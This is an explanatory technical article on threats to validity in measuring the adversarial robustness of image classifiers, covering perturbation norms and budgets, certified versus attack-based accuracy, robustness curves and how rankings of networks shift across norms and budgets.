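# Is evaluating the robustness of deep networks an open problem? Threats to validity in choosing a robustness metric

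## What is being measured, and what would make the measurement valid?

The robustness of a deep network is the degree to which it keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change, whether through noise, bad weather in front of a camera or a deliberate attack. Researchers summarize robustness as a number, which they use to rank networks, choose between training methods and check other measurements. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared 25 measures across 100 image-recognition networks. Under the heading "Threats to validity", they acknowledged that they had used the most popular robustness metrics but did not know to what extent these "can actually reflect the robustness of the models". They added that evaluating robustness was still an open problem. Their concern extends well beyond their own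 study, and addressing it requires an exact account of what such metrics measure and a standard for judging whether a measurement is valid.

### Classifiers and attackers

Most work on robustness concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, passes them through many layers of weighted sums and simple functions, and outputs a score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these to between 0 and 1.

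An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. For example, any viewer still sees a frog in the altered image, but the network answers "truck". Such inputs are worth looking for even where no attacker exists. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find the failure.

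The search needs rules, called a threat model, a term borrowed from computer security. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. Someone hiding a malicious program from a detector, for example, wants it labelled "benign" and gains nothing if a benign program is labelled malicious. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker has the network's complete design and weights, since nobody can count on keeping a defence secret. Most studies limit how much the attacker can change the input. Without such rules, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker who may change the whole image can always cause an error.

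### The size of a change

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and four are in common use. For example, an image with four pixel values might undergo the change δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

- ℓ0 counts the changed values: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the changes, ignoring their signs: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- ℓ2 is straight-line length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2025), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give the general formula for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, which is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) with p equal to 1, equal to 2, or growing without limit. ℓ0 is a count and not strictly a norm, though it is usually grouped with the others.

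The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that a test allows. Its meaning depends on the norm. For example, a budget of 0.45 allows the change above in ℓ∞ but not in ℓ2. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets the attacker change any or all of the 3,072 values by up to eight steps each on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

### From single images to a score

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget, so a single harmful change among billions of harmless ones is enough to lose the image. The link between them is the minimal perturbation δ\*(x), the smallest change in the chosen norm that makes the network misclassify the image x. Its size is zero for an image that the network gets wrong from the start. Scionis, Melis and colleagues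 (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write robust accuracy as the share of test images whose minimal perturbation exceeds the budget:

robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) · Σ 1[ ‖δ\*(x)‖ > ε ]

The sum runs over the n test images, and the bracket counts 1 where the condition holds and 0 where it does not.

Suppose five test images have minimal perturbations of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09 in ℓ∞. The network's clean accuracy is 80%, since it misclassifies the first image without any perturbation. At a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), only the last two images have minimal perturbations larger than ε, so robust accuracy is 40%. At ε = 0.015 it would be 60%. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve, and a published robust accuracy is one point on it.

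Robustness is also commonly defined as the average minimal perturbation, which can change while robust accuracy stays the same. In the example, the average is 0.032. If a new training method raised the last image's minimal perturbation from 0.09 to 0.49 and left the other four unchanged, the average would more than triple, to 0.112, but robust accuracy at 8/255 would stay at 40%. Whether the network has become more robust therefore depends on the definition chosen beforehand.

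### Bounds from above and below

Nobody can try every change within a budget. What researchers can do is trap the true figure between two others, measured on the same network, images, norm and budget:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack

The right-hand side comes from attacks, which search for harmful changes to an image. When an attack finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the changed image through the network. When it finds none, the score counts the image as robust, even though the search may have been poor. A stronger attack therefore lowers the reported figure and brings it closer to the true value, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains. The left-hand side comes from proofs that no harmful change exists within the budget. This figure can be too low, because a robust image counts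 against the network if the method fails to prove it robust.

For some small networks, an exact method can determine whether each image can be misclassified within the budget, which shows how far off the two bounds were. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) did this in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, under ℓ∞ changes. Their error rates are given as accuracies in the table. The four networks share one architecture of 4,804 units, and each was trained to be robust at its own budget. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves a change step by step.

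| Budget ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Certified accuracy, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At a budget of 0.1, the attack's figure is about a quarter of a point too high, which would hardly matter. At 0.4, it is almost ten points too high, and the certified figure is more than thirteen points too low. Someone with only the attack's results could not tell that the attack's error was harmless at 0.1 but serious at 0.4.

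Exact answers are usually infeasible to compute for larger networks because there are too many combinations of unit behavior to examine. Many networks use units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Within the perturbation budget, some units could receive either a positive or a negative input, and in the worst case each of these doubles the number of combinations. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, so no known method solves every case without the computation growing extremely fast as networks get larger.

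A network's size only partly determines how hard it is to verify exactly. The exact method of Tjeng and colleagues ran out of time on just 0.31% of images for a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, which had been trained in a way that made it easy to verify. The method had more trouble with an MNIST network of 500 units, because about 300 of them could be either active or inactive under the allowed perturbations of a typical image. With a limit of twenty minutes per image, it could only show that the true robust accuracy was between 69.19% and 85.64%.

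Verification software has since become much faster, but the gap remains. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem. They describe two CIFAR-10 networks, one wider than the other, on which the competition's winning program was run at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. For the wider network, the program certified 60.28% of the test images and left 14.33% undecided after 1,000 seconds each, so the true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. For the narrower network, the range is 66.04% to 72.62%. The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the ranges overlap, so the figures do not show which network is more robust. Both networks were also trained in a way meant to make proofs easier. Dong and colleagues worked with ordinary architectures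 and used approximate scores because proofs did not scale that far.

### One input or all of them

A network is locally robust at an input if no change within the budget alters its answer. Global robustness requires this at every input. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) drew this distinction and found global robustness much harder to prove. Izza and Marques-Silva show that, taken literally, global robustness is impossible for a classifier with continuous inputs at any budget above zero, unless the classifier gives every input the same answer.

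If an input gradually changes into one with a different answer, the classifier's answer flips somewhere along the way. Inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together and still get different labels. In the paper's example, the input is a single number x. The classifier, fitted to five data points, answers 1 when 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 is at least zero, so its answer flips at about x = 0.6946. An attacker starting there can change the answer with any budget, however small.

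How serious this is depends on which inputs count. The proof covers every combination of input values, including images of static that no camera would produce. Researchers have also proposed weaker requirements. Katz and colleagues require only that the network's output scores change little, while another proposal lets the network decline to answer near a boundary. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of global robustness. Robust accuracy avoids the difficulty because it only counts local results at the test images. Those results generalize to other inputs only to the extent that the test images are a representative sample of them.

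### Four kinds of validity

A score can be correct and still fail to support the conclusion someone draws from it. A reason it might fail is called a threat to validity. Social scientists, and later software engineers, have classified these threats by the kind of validity they affect.

A metric has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. Robustness is a broad property, which a draft international standard discussed by Wang and colleagues defines by how well an AI system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". Robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞ covers only one circumstance, and even there it can measure the wrong thing. Many attacks use the network's gradients to find pixel changes that increase the error, and some defences make those gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes this gradient masking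 as a source of deceptive robustness claims. Accuracy under a gradient attack is still an upper bound on a masked network's true robust accuracy, but it may be so much higher that it mostly measures how badly the attack worked.

A study has internal validity if the cause it names produced the difference it reports. If a network trained with a new method keeps 55% accuracy under a brief attack, and its rival keeps 50% under a long one, the difference may come from the training or from the shorter attack. Such mismatches are fairly common in research on attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists differences in the models and metrics that researchers choose, the correctness of their code, and the computing time they allow each attack.

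External validity is whether a result holds for other data, networks and attacks. Dong and colleagues used two datasets and warned that their results might be specific to those datasets. The warning was justified, since one family of architectures in their study often showed correlations opposite to those of the others.

That leaves statistical conclusion validity, which is whether the data are sufficient, and the analysis sound enough, to tell a real difference from chance. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) tests a proposed metric on samples of 500 images, which its authors consider enough for stable estimates of relative trends. That sample would be small for ranking networks by robust accuracy. If the true accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±4.4 percentage points for a random sample of 500 images and about ±1 point for 10,000. Testing two networks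 on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because images that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Proofs of robustness do not remove sampling error, because a certificate proves robustness only for its own image, and the share of images that a method can certify is still estimated from a sample.

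## How far do the norm and the size of the perturbation decide which network wins?

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the norm and perturbation budget that the tester chose. Networks with similar training often rank in roughly the same order under different norms, but among networks trained in different ways, changing the norm can move one from first place to sixteenth. The reason is easiest to see in a classifier simple enough to analyze by hand.

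### Distance to a straight boundary

A linear classifier with two classes computes w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and chooses a class by the sign of the result. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where w·x + b = 0. To change the answer at x, an attacker must add a change δ that takes the result to zero or beyond, which requires |w·δ| ≥ |w·x + b|. The right-hand side is the classifier's margin at x.

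A change of a given size can move the total only so far. Hölder's inequality gives the limit:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ · ‖w‖\*

Here ‖w‖\* is the size of the weights in the dual norm. The dual of ℓp is the norm ℓq for which 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1, and ℓ2 pairs with itself. Combining the two conditions gives the smallest change that can work, which is the distance from x to the boundary:

ℓp distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

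Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that the attacker can always reach this minimum. In ℓ∞, the attacker shifts every input value by the same amount, up or down depending on which does harm, and the effects add up to that amount times the sum of the absolute weights. In ℓ1, the attacker puts the entire change into the value with the largest absolute weight. In ℓ2, the best change points along w.

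Suppose two linear classifiers, A and B, each take four input values. A has weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and B has weights (1, 1, 1, 1). At some input, A has a margin of 0.3 and B has a margin of 0.8.

| Norm of the change | Divide the margin by | Distance for A | Distance for B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest weight | 0.3 / 1 = 0.3 | 0.8 / 1 = 0.8 | B |
| ℓ2 | length of w | 0.3 / 1 = 0.3 | 0.8 / 2 = 0.4 | B |
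| ℓ∞ | sum of weights | 0.3 / 1 = 0.3 | 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 | A |

A depends on a single value, so an attacker gains nothing by also changing the other three. B depends on all four, so an attacker who can change every value slightly can combine four small effects. All six distances are exact, so a better attack would not resolve the disagreement.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) shows that, for any one linear classifier, switching norms multiplies every input's distance to the decision boundary by the same constant. From ℓ∞ to ℓ2 the constant is 1 for A and 2 for B, which is why their ranking reverses. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so changing the norm can also reorder the inputs of a single network. Göpfert and colleagues illustrate this with a parabolic boundary and a set of points that all lie at ℓ2 distance 1 from it. These points all fail at the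 same budget in ℓ2, but at different budgets in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, depending on the boundary's orientation near each point.

They also observe that, at the same numerical budget, ℓ∞ allows every change that ℓ1 or ℓ2 allows, so robustness in ℓ∞ implies robustness in the other two. This is correct but seldom useful, because testers use different numbers for different norms. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust networks, uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. With these budgets, neither test includes the other. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget.

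### Curves that cross

The robustness curve plots robust accuracy, ρ(ε), against the perturbation budget ε. It starts at clean accuracy and never rises as ε grows. The tester's choice of budget can affect which of two networks wins if their curves cross, but not if one curve lies above the other throughout.

Few researchers reported whole curves when Risse and colleagues argued for them in 2020. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one perturbation budget and five for a handful. The other five covered budgets extensively, three of them because they analysed a certification method that produces a radius for each image anyway.

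Risse and colleagues then tested five small CIFAR-10 networks, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with PGD attacks in ℓ∞. The table shows robust accuracy, converted from the error rates they report. "Robust loss" means training on a provable bound on the worst-case error. "Margin" methods push the decision boundary away from the training images.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
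|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255, third at 4/255, and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. It is last by only one point, which means little. Its reversal against robust loss is much clearer, from five points ahead to nineteen behind. All three budgets were ordinary choices in the literature of the time, but they were demanding for these networks. Risse and colleagues give a training budget of 2/255 for the CIFAR-10 network with margin plus adversarial training, so the budget in the right-hand column is four times as large.

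In theory, two classifiers can swap rank any number of times as the perturbation budget grows. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of budgets with no member in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier wins at every budget in the first set and the other wins at every budget in the second.

A small version of their construction uses seven points on a number line and two classifiers, one with its boundary at −4 and the other at +4. Three points lie to the left of −4, one at a distance of 0.5 and two at 2.5. Four points lie to the right of +4, two at a distance of 1.5 and two at 3.5. Both classifiers label all seven correctly. A perturbation of size 4 or less can push the points on the left across only the −4 boundary, and those on the right across only the +4 boundary. At budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left-hand classifier therefore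 fails on 1, 1, 3 and 3 points and the right-hand one on 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the winner changes each time the budget increases.

The theorem shows that a ranking of networks at a few perturbation budgets need not hold at others. It does not establish how often this happens with real networks, because the data were constructed for the proof.

### How many images fail, and how easily

Even when the norm and the maximum perturbation size are fixed, a tester can either count failures or measure how small a change causes them. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) named both measures in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. Let r(x) be the ℓ∞ distance from the input x to the nearest input for which the network gives a different answer.

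- Adversarial frequency is the probability that r(x) ≤ ε.
- Adversarial severity is the average of r(x) over the inputs with r(x) ≤ ε. A smaller value is worse, because it means that smaller changes suffice.

Frequency is close to one minus robust accuracy, except that it counts any change of answer, even when the original answer was wrong. Bastani and colleagues considered frequency more important than severity, which they proposed using to separate networks with similar frequencies.

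They tested a network for handwritten digits with ε set to 20 steps on the 0–255 scale, then trained it further on adversarial examples. After two rounds, the network failed on fewer digits (frequency fell from 7.15% to 5.03%), but the remaining failures took slightly smaller changes (severity fell from 12.4 steps to 11.7).

That need not mean that any digit became easier to attack. Severity is the average distance over failures only, so when training moves an image from just below the threshold to above it, a large value drops out of the average. Suppose three images have distances of 4, 10 and 18, and further training moves the last one to 25, past the threshold, without affecting the others. Severity goes from 10.7 to 7, which counts as worse, although no image's distance fell. The published figures fit this explanation. Severity would have changed exactly as reported if training had moved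 2.12% of the images, whose distances had averaged about 14 steps, past the threshold and left the others unchanged. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, both measures improved, with frequency going from 61.5% to 59.6% and severity from 2.82 steps to 3.88.

Averaging the minimal perturbation over all images avoids this problem. This average equals the area under the robustness curve, provided that the curve falls to zero. The five images in the earlier example have minimal perturbations of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, which average 0.032. The area under their curve is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05, which is also 0.032.

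### Thirty networks under four norms

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used that area to rank 30 networks from the research literature, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They measured each network in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on 1,000 images per norm. Their attacks look for the smallest harmful change to each image, so a single run produces a whole curve. Several attacks shared a limit of 12,000 passes through the network, and the researchers used the smallest change that any of them found.

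Their score, the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), compares each network with an imaginary one. For every image, they take the largest minimal perturbation achieved by any network in the pool. The curve built from these values is the "defence frontier", and the index is a ratio of areas:

DOI(f) = ∫ ρ_f(ε) dε / ∫ ρ\*(ε) dε

Here ρ_f is the curve of network f and ρ\* is the frontier. Both integrals run from zero to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Suppose one network has minimal perturbations of 0.02 and 0.06 on two images, and another has 0.05 and 0.01. The frontier takes 0.05 and 0.06, which average 0.055. The networks average 0.04 and 0.03, so they score 73% and 55%.

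The index has the same denominator for every network, so it ranks networks exactly as their average minimal perturbation would. Adding a stronger network to the pool can lower all the scores but cannot change the order of the networks already in it.

The table gives the places of six CIFAR-10 networks out of 20, using the study's labels.

| Network | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
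| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C12 | ℓ∞ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C6, C8, C11 and C16 each rank first in the norm they were trained for, but all except C11 fall in the bottom quarter in at least one other norm. C12 always ranks between sixth and eighth. Someone who doesn't know which kind of perturbation to expect might reasonably prefer C12 to any of those four.

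Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks at ten perturbation budgets with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks used by RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places across these budgets. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, all ten moved at least two places. The researchers conclude that a ranking at a single budget is brittle.

Those counts, however, include very small and very large budgets. At budgets close to zero, the networks rank nearly as they do by clean accuracy, and at budgets where most images are already misclassified, the ranking depends on the few that remain. Comparing the ranking at the usual budget with the ranking by area better shows what a leaderboard's readers would have missed. Rank correlation measures how well the two agree, and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the 20 CIFAR-10 networks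 in ℓ∞, the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.99 between robust accuracy at 8/255 and the area-based index. No network with a score above zero moves by more than two places.

The same comparison in ℓ2, at the usual budget of 0.5, gives about 0.80. Most of the disagreement comes from C8, which rises from 14th place to third, and C9, which rises from 15th to seventh. No other network moves by more than four places. C8 and C9 are also the only networks whose training included ℓ1 perturbations. Some of the disagreement is due to chance. Eleven networks score between 62.2% and 70.4% at this budget, and with 1,000 images each score has a margin of error of about three points, which is enough to span several places.

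Training explains much of the disagreement between norms as well. The index values yield the following rank correlations between the ℓ2 order and the ℓ∞ order:

| Group | Networks | Rank correlation, ℓ2 with ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all | 20 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ only | 12 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, all trained against ℓ∞ | 10 | 0.90 |

Across all 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the ℓ2 ranking barely predicts the ℓ∞ ranking. The two agree somewhat better among networks with the same training norm, though C6 still drops from first to tenth of 12. The high figure for ImageNet is partly due to the wide gap between its strong and weak networks. In ℓ2, five have index values of at least 66.7% and the other five at most 41.2%, and a ranking is easy to reproduce when the groups are so far apart.

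Ranking networks by area can also put the wrong one first for a particular purpose. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network C19 keeps 70.3% of images and C9 keeps 58.9%. Their curves cross beyond that budget, and C9's lead at large budgets puts it slightly ahead on the index, with 60.4% to 59.5%. C19 is still the better choice for someone who expects changes of up to 0.5. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area does not show at which budgets a network is strong, and they advise users to consider which budgets matter to them. Their index removes the need to name a single budget, but it gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the last image on the frontier fails, a weighting that would suit few applications.

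If one network's curve lies above another's at every perturbation budget, the first network wins however the budgets are weighted. In ℓ∞, for example, C6 beats C9 at every budget. Scionis and colleagues use such cases to save computation. They compare a quick measurement of a new network with a full measurement of an established one, and reject the new network if its curve is already lower everywhere, since searching further for adversarial examples could only lower it more.

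### Training against several norms at once

One response to the conflict between norms is to train a network for all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* and found that it can involve a trade-off in robustness between norms, which they proved unavoidable in an artificial case.

Tramèr and Boneh's artificial data have two classes, −1 and +1. One strong input value equals the class most of the time. A large number d of weak values each lean towards the correct class by a tiny amount η, which is too little to be useful individually, but their sum is informative. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can make every weak value lean the wrong way but can barely change the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong value from +1 to −1, but would achieve almost nothing by spreading that budget over all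 the weak values. A classifier must therefore rely on the strong value to resist ℓ∞ changes and on the weak values to resist ℓ1 changes. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can have an error rate below 50%, averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

The trade-off is milder on real images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained against several kinds of perturbation usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error on each kind than networks trained against that kind alone. The exception was an MNIST network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together, which appeared robust to all three only because of gradient masking. Attacks that do not use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

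A network meant for several norms also needs a score that covers them. Tramèr and Boneh distinguish the average error across the kinds of change from the error against an attacker who picks the worst kind for each image. They prefer the worst-case measure for security. Other researchers report it as union accuracy, the share of images that survive every kind of change. *S2O* (2026) uses the term this way, but *Generalist++* (2025) defines its "union" score as the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies. If a network classifies 60% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attack and 70% under ℓ2 attack, that average is 65%, while the share that survives both attacks could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

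Union accuracy also depends on the budget chosen for each norm. One of the two sets of budgets in *S2O* is 2/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. On CIFAR-10, a change of 2/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of only about 0.43, so the ℓ2 test already includes every change that the ℓ∞ test allows. The ℓ∞ requirement therefore adds nothing, and the score measures robustness only in ℓ2 and ℓ1. The ℓ∞ requirement does affect the score with the other set, which has budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1.5 in ℓ2.

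Training against several norms does not guarantee the best worst-case accuracy, either. In the study by Scionis and colleagues, C9 was trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and its lowest accuracy across the three norms at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets is 36.0%. C11 was trained against ℓ2 alone, and its lowest accuracy is 43.6%, the highest minimum in the pool. These figures are upper bounds on union accuracy, and the two networks differ in more than their training norms, so the comparison does not show which training method is better.

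Passing a separate test in each norm may not be enough. Tramèr and Boneh consider an attacker who mixes two kinds of change, each at reduced strength. They prove that mixing changes from two ℓp norms gives the attacker no advantage against linear classifiers, and they found the same for their CIFAR-10 networks. But combining ℓ∞ noise with a small rotation produced a stronger attack than either one alone.

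### The case for one fixed budget

Some recent work has found that the norm and size of the perturbation make little difference. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) studies patterns that help predict a label but that small changes can destroy. Its main trends held when the ℓ∞ budget doubled from 4/255 to 8/255. Robust networks still lost some ordinary accuracy, and networks trained only on the fragile patterns still did well above chance. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), which tests networks as models of the brain, found highly consistent results with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Both studies test for a broad effect, which is less sensitive to the budget than the exact ranking of networks.

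*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement, a rank correlation of 0.972 between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ across 42 pretrained image encoders. It ranks encoders by the extra damage an attack does when it takes many steps instead of one, so the correlation does not show that robust accuracies agree. The correlation was also measured at a very small ℓ∞ budget of 0.375/255. It fell to 0.623 at 1/255, where the typical encoder was correct on only about 6% of images. Still, these encoders mostly had no training against any particular norm, so the high agreement fits the 30-network study, where the sharpest conflicts came from networks specialized for different norms.

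Croce and colleagues defend fixed budgets because a leaderboard with one norm and one budget sets every team the same target. Their own leaderboard had collected more than 120 evaluations on that basis. They rank networks only under the kind of perturbation used in training, and they criticize an earlier benchmark for testing networks under threat models they were not trained for and for using excessively large perturbations. If a team claims robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, a failure at 32/255 or in ℓ1 does not refute the claim.

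This is a good argument when the aim is to find out which training methods work. It is weaker when someone has to choose a network to deploy, because an attacker need not keep to the training conditions. A fixed target also favours networks trained for it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compares a network with ordinary training to networks trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, and finds that robustness does not carry over from one budget to another. Of the curves Risse and colleagues plotted, those for two sets of small greyscale images change slope at roughly the training budget. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which training moves the boundary only just past the tested distance.

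The fixed budgets also need a justification. Croce and colleagues say they adopted values from the literature, chosen so that the correct label should stay the same under every allowed change. Risse and colleagues looked through the same literature and found no reasons given for the usual values. They proposed measuring the distance between the closest two images with different labels. Any classifier gives the point halfway between them a single label, so at a budget of half that distance it must fail on at least one of the two. In ℓ∞, the smallest distance they found for CIFAR-10 was 0.27, which puts the limit at 0.135, more than four times the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). For a set of German traffic signs, the smallest distance was 0.07, and the limit of 0.035 is barely above 8/255. The budget of 0.3 that is common for MNIST is far above both limits.

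## Does a small change in the pixels leave the right answer unchanged?

Norm-based metrics rely on the assumption that the correct label stays the same for every change within the budget, because nobody looks at the changed images during a test. The software compares the network's answer for each changed image with the label of the original photograph and counts any difference as an error.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state the assumption formally. Let O(x) be the label that people would give the input x, with a "garbage" label for inputs that show nothing they could name. The assumption is that

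O(x + δ) = O(x) whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A norm can measure a harmless change as large, in which case the test leaves out changes that the network ought to withstand. It can also measure a change that alters the right answer as small, and the test then counts a wrong answer as correct.

### Harmless changes that count as large

If an image consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest possible change in every norm, but the image still shows the same stripes. The effect is less extreme in photographs. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measured two CIFAR-10 photographs that another team had slightly shifted and rotated. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the distances were at least 15.83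 in ℓ2 and 0.87 in ℓ∞, both more than 25 times RobustBench's budgets. People still see a dog and a horse in these images, but the attacked networks classified them as a cat and a truck. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that training against ℓ∞ changes does not remove this weakness.

Changes in lighting cause a similar problem. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows an MNIST 7 and an MNIST 9 that are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Lightening 600 of the 7's black background pixels by 0.2 each would move it farther, by 4.9, but nobody would misread the digit. ℓ∞ handles this case better because the lightened 7 is only 0.2 from the original, while the 9 is 0.996 away.

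### Small changes that alter what people see

To test the opposite failure, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images. Each person saw 25 images from one of three groups: originals, ordinary adversarial examples, or images at a similar distance from the originals but made to mislead people as well as the network. For ℓ0, a team member edited digits by hand. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the researchers ran similar attacks for the second and third groups, but steered the second towards high structural similarity (SSIM) with the original and the third towards low. SSIM is a formula for comparing images that often matches human judgements of image quality.

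The table shows how often people chose the original label.

| Norm and size of change | Originals | Ordinary adversarial examples | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The size of the change barely differs between the last two columns, so it cannot explain why people did so much worse in the final one. Their confidence was 4.19 on a five-point scale for the misleading digits, but only about 3 for the misleading photographs. The digits had apparently turned into other digits, while many of the photographs had become hard to recognize.

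These changes were large for CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 distance was twelve times RobustBench's ℓ2 budget, and the ℓ∞ distance was about three times its ℓ∞ budget. The study therefore shows that a norm is a poor measure of similarity in general, but not that the usual CIFAR-10 budgets are too large.

### When keeping the same answer is the mistake

An invariance-based adversarial example is an image altered within the perturbation budget so that the right answer changes but the network's answer does not. The network is then wrong, but robust accuracy counts its answer as correct because it matches the original label.

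Tramèr and colleagues made such examples from MNIST digits. In the ℓ0 version, a program takes a digit, such as an 8, and searches the training set for digits of other classes. It rotates and shifts these slightly and picks the one closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. It then groups the pixels that differ into clusters and looks for the smallest set of clusters that makes the 8 look like a 3 when copied into it. A simpler version works in ℓ∞. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand within the ℓ∞ budget.

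Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images, and the successful attacks changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. The automatic ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 21% of images at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. Editing the digits by hand succeeded 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

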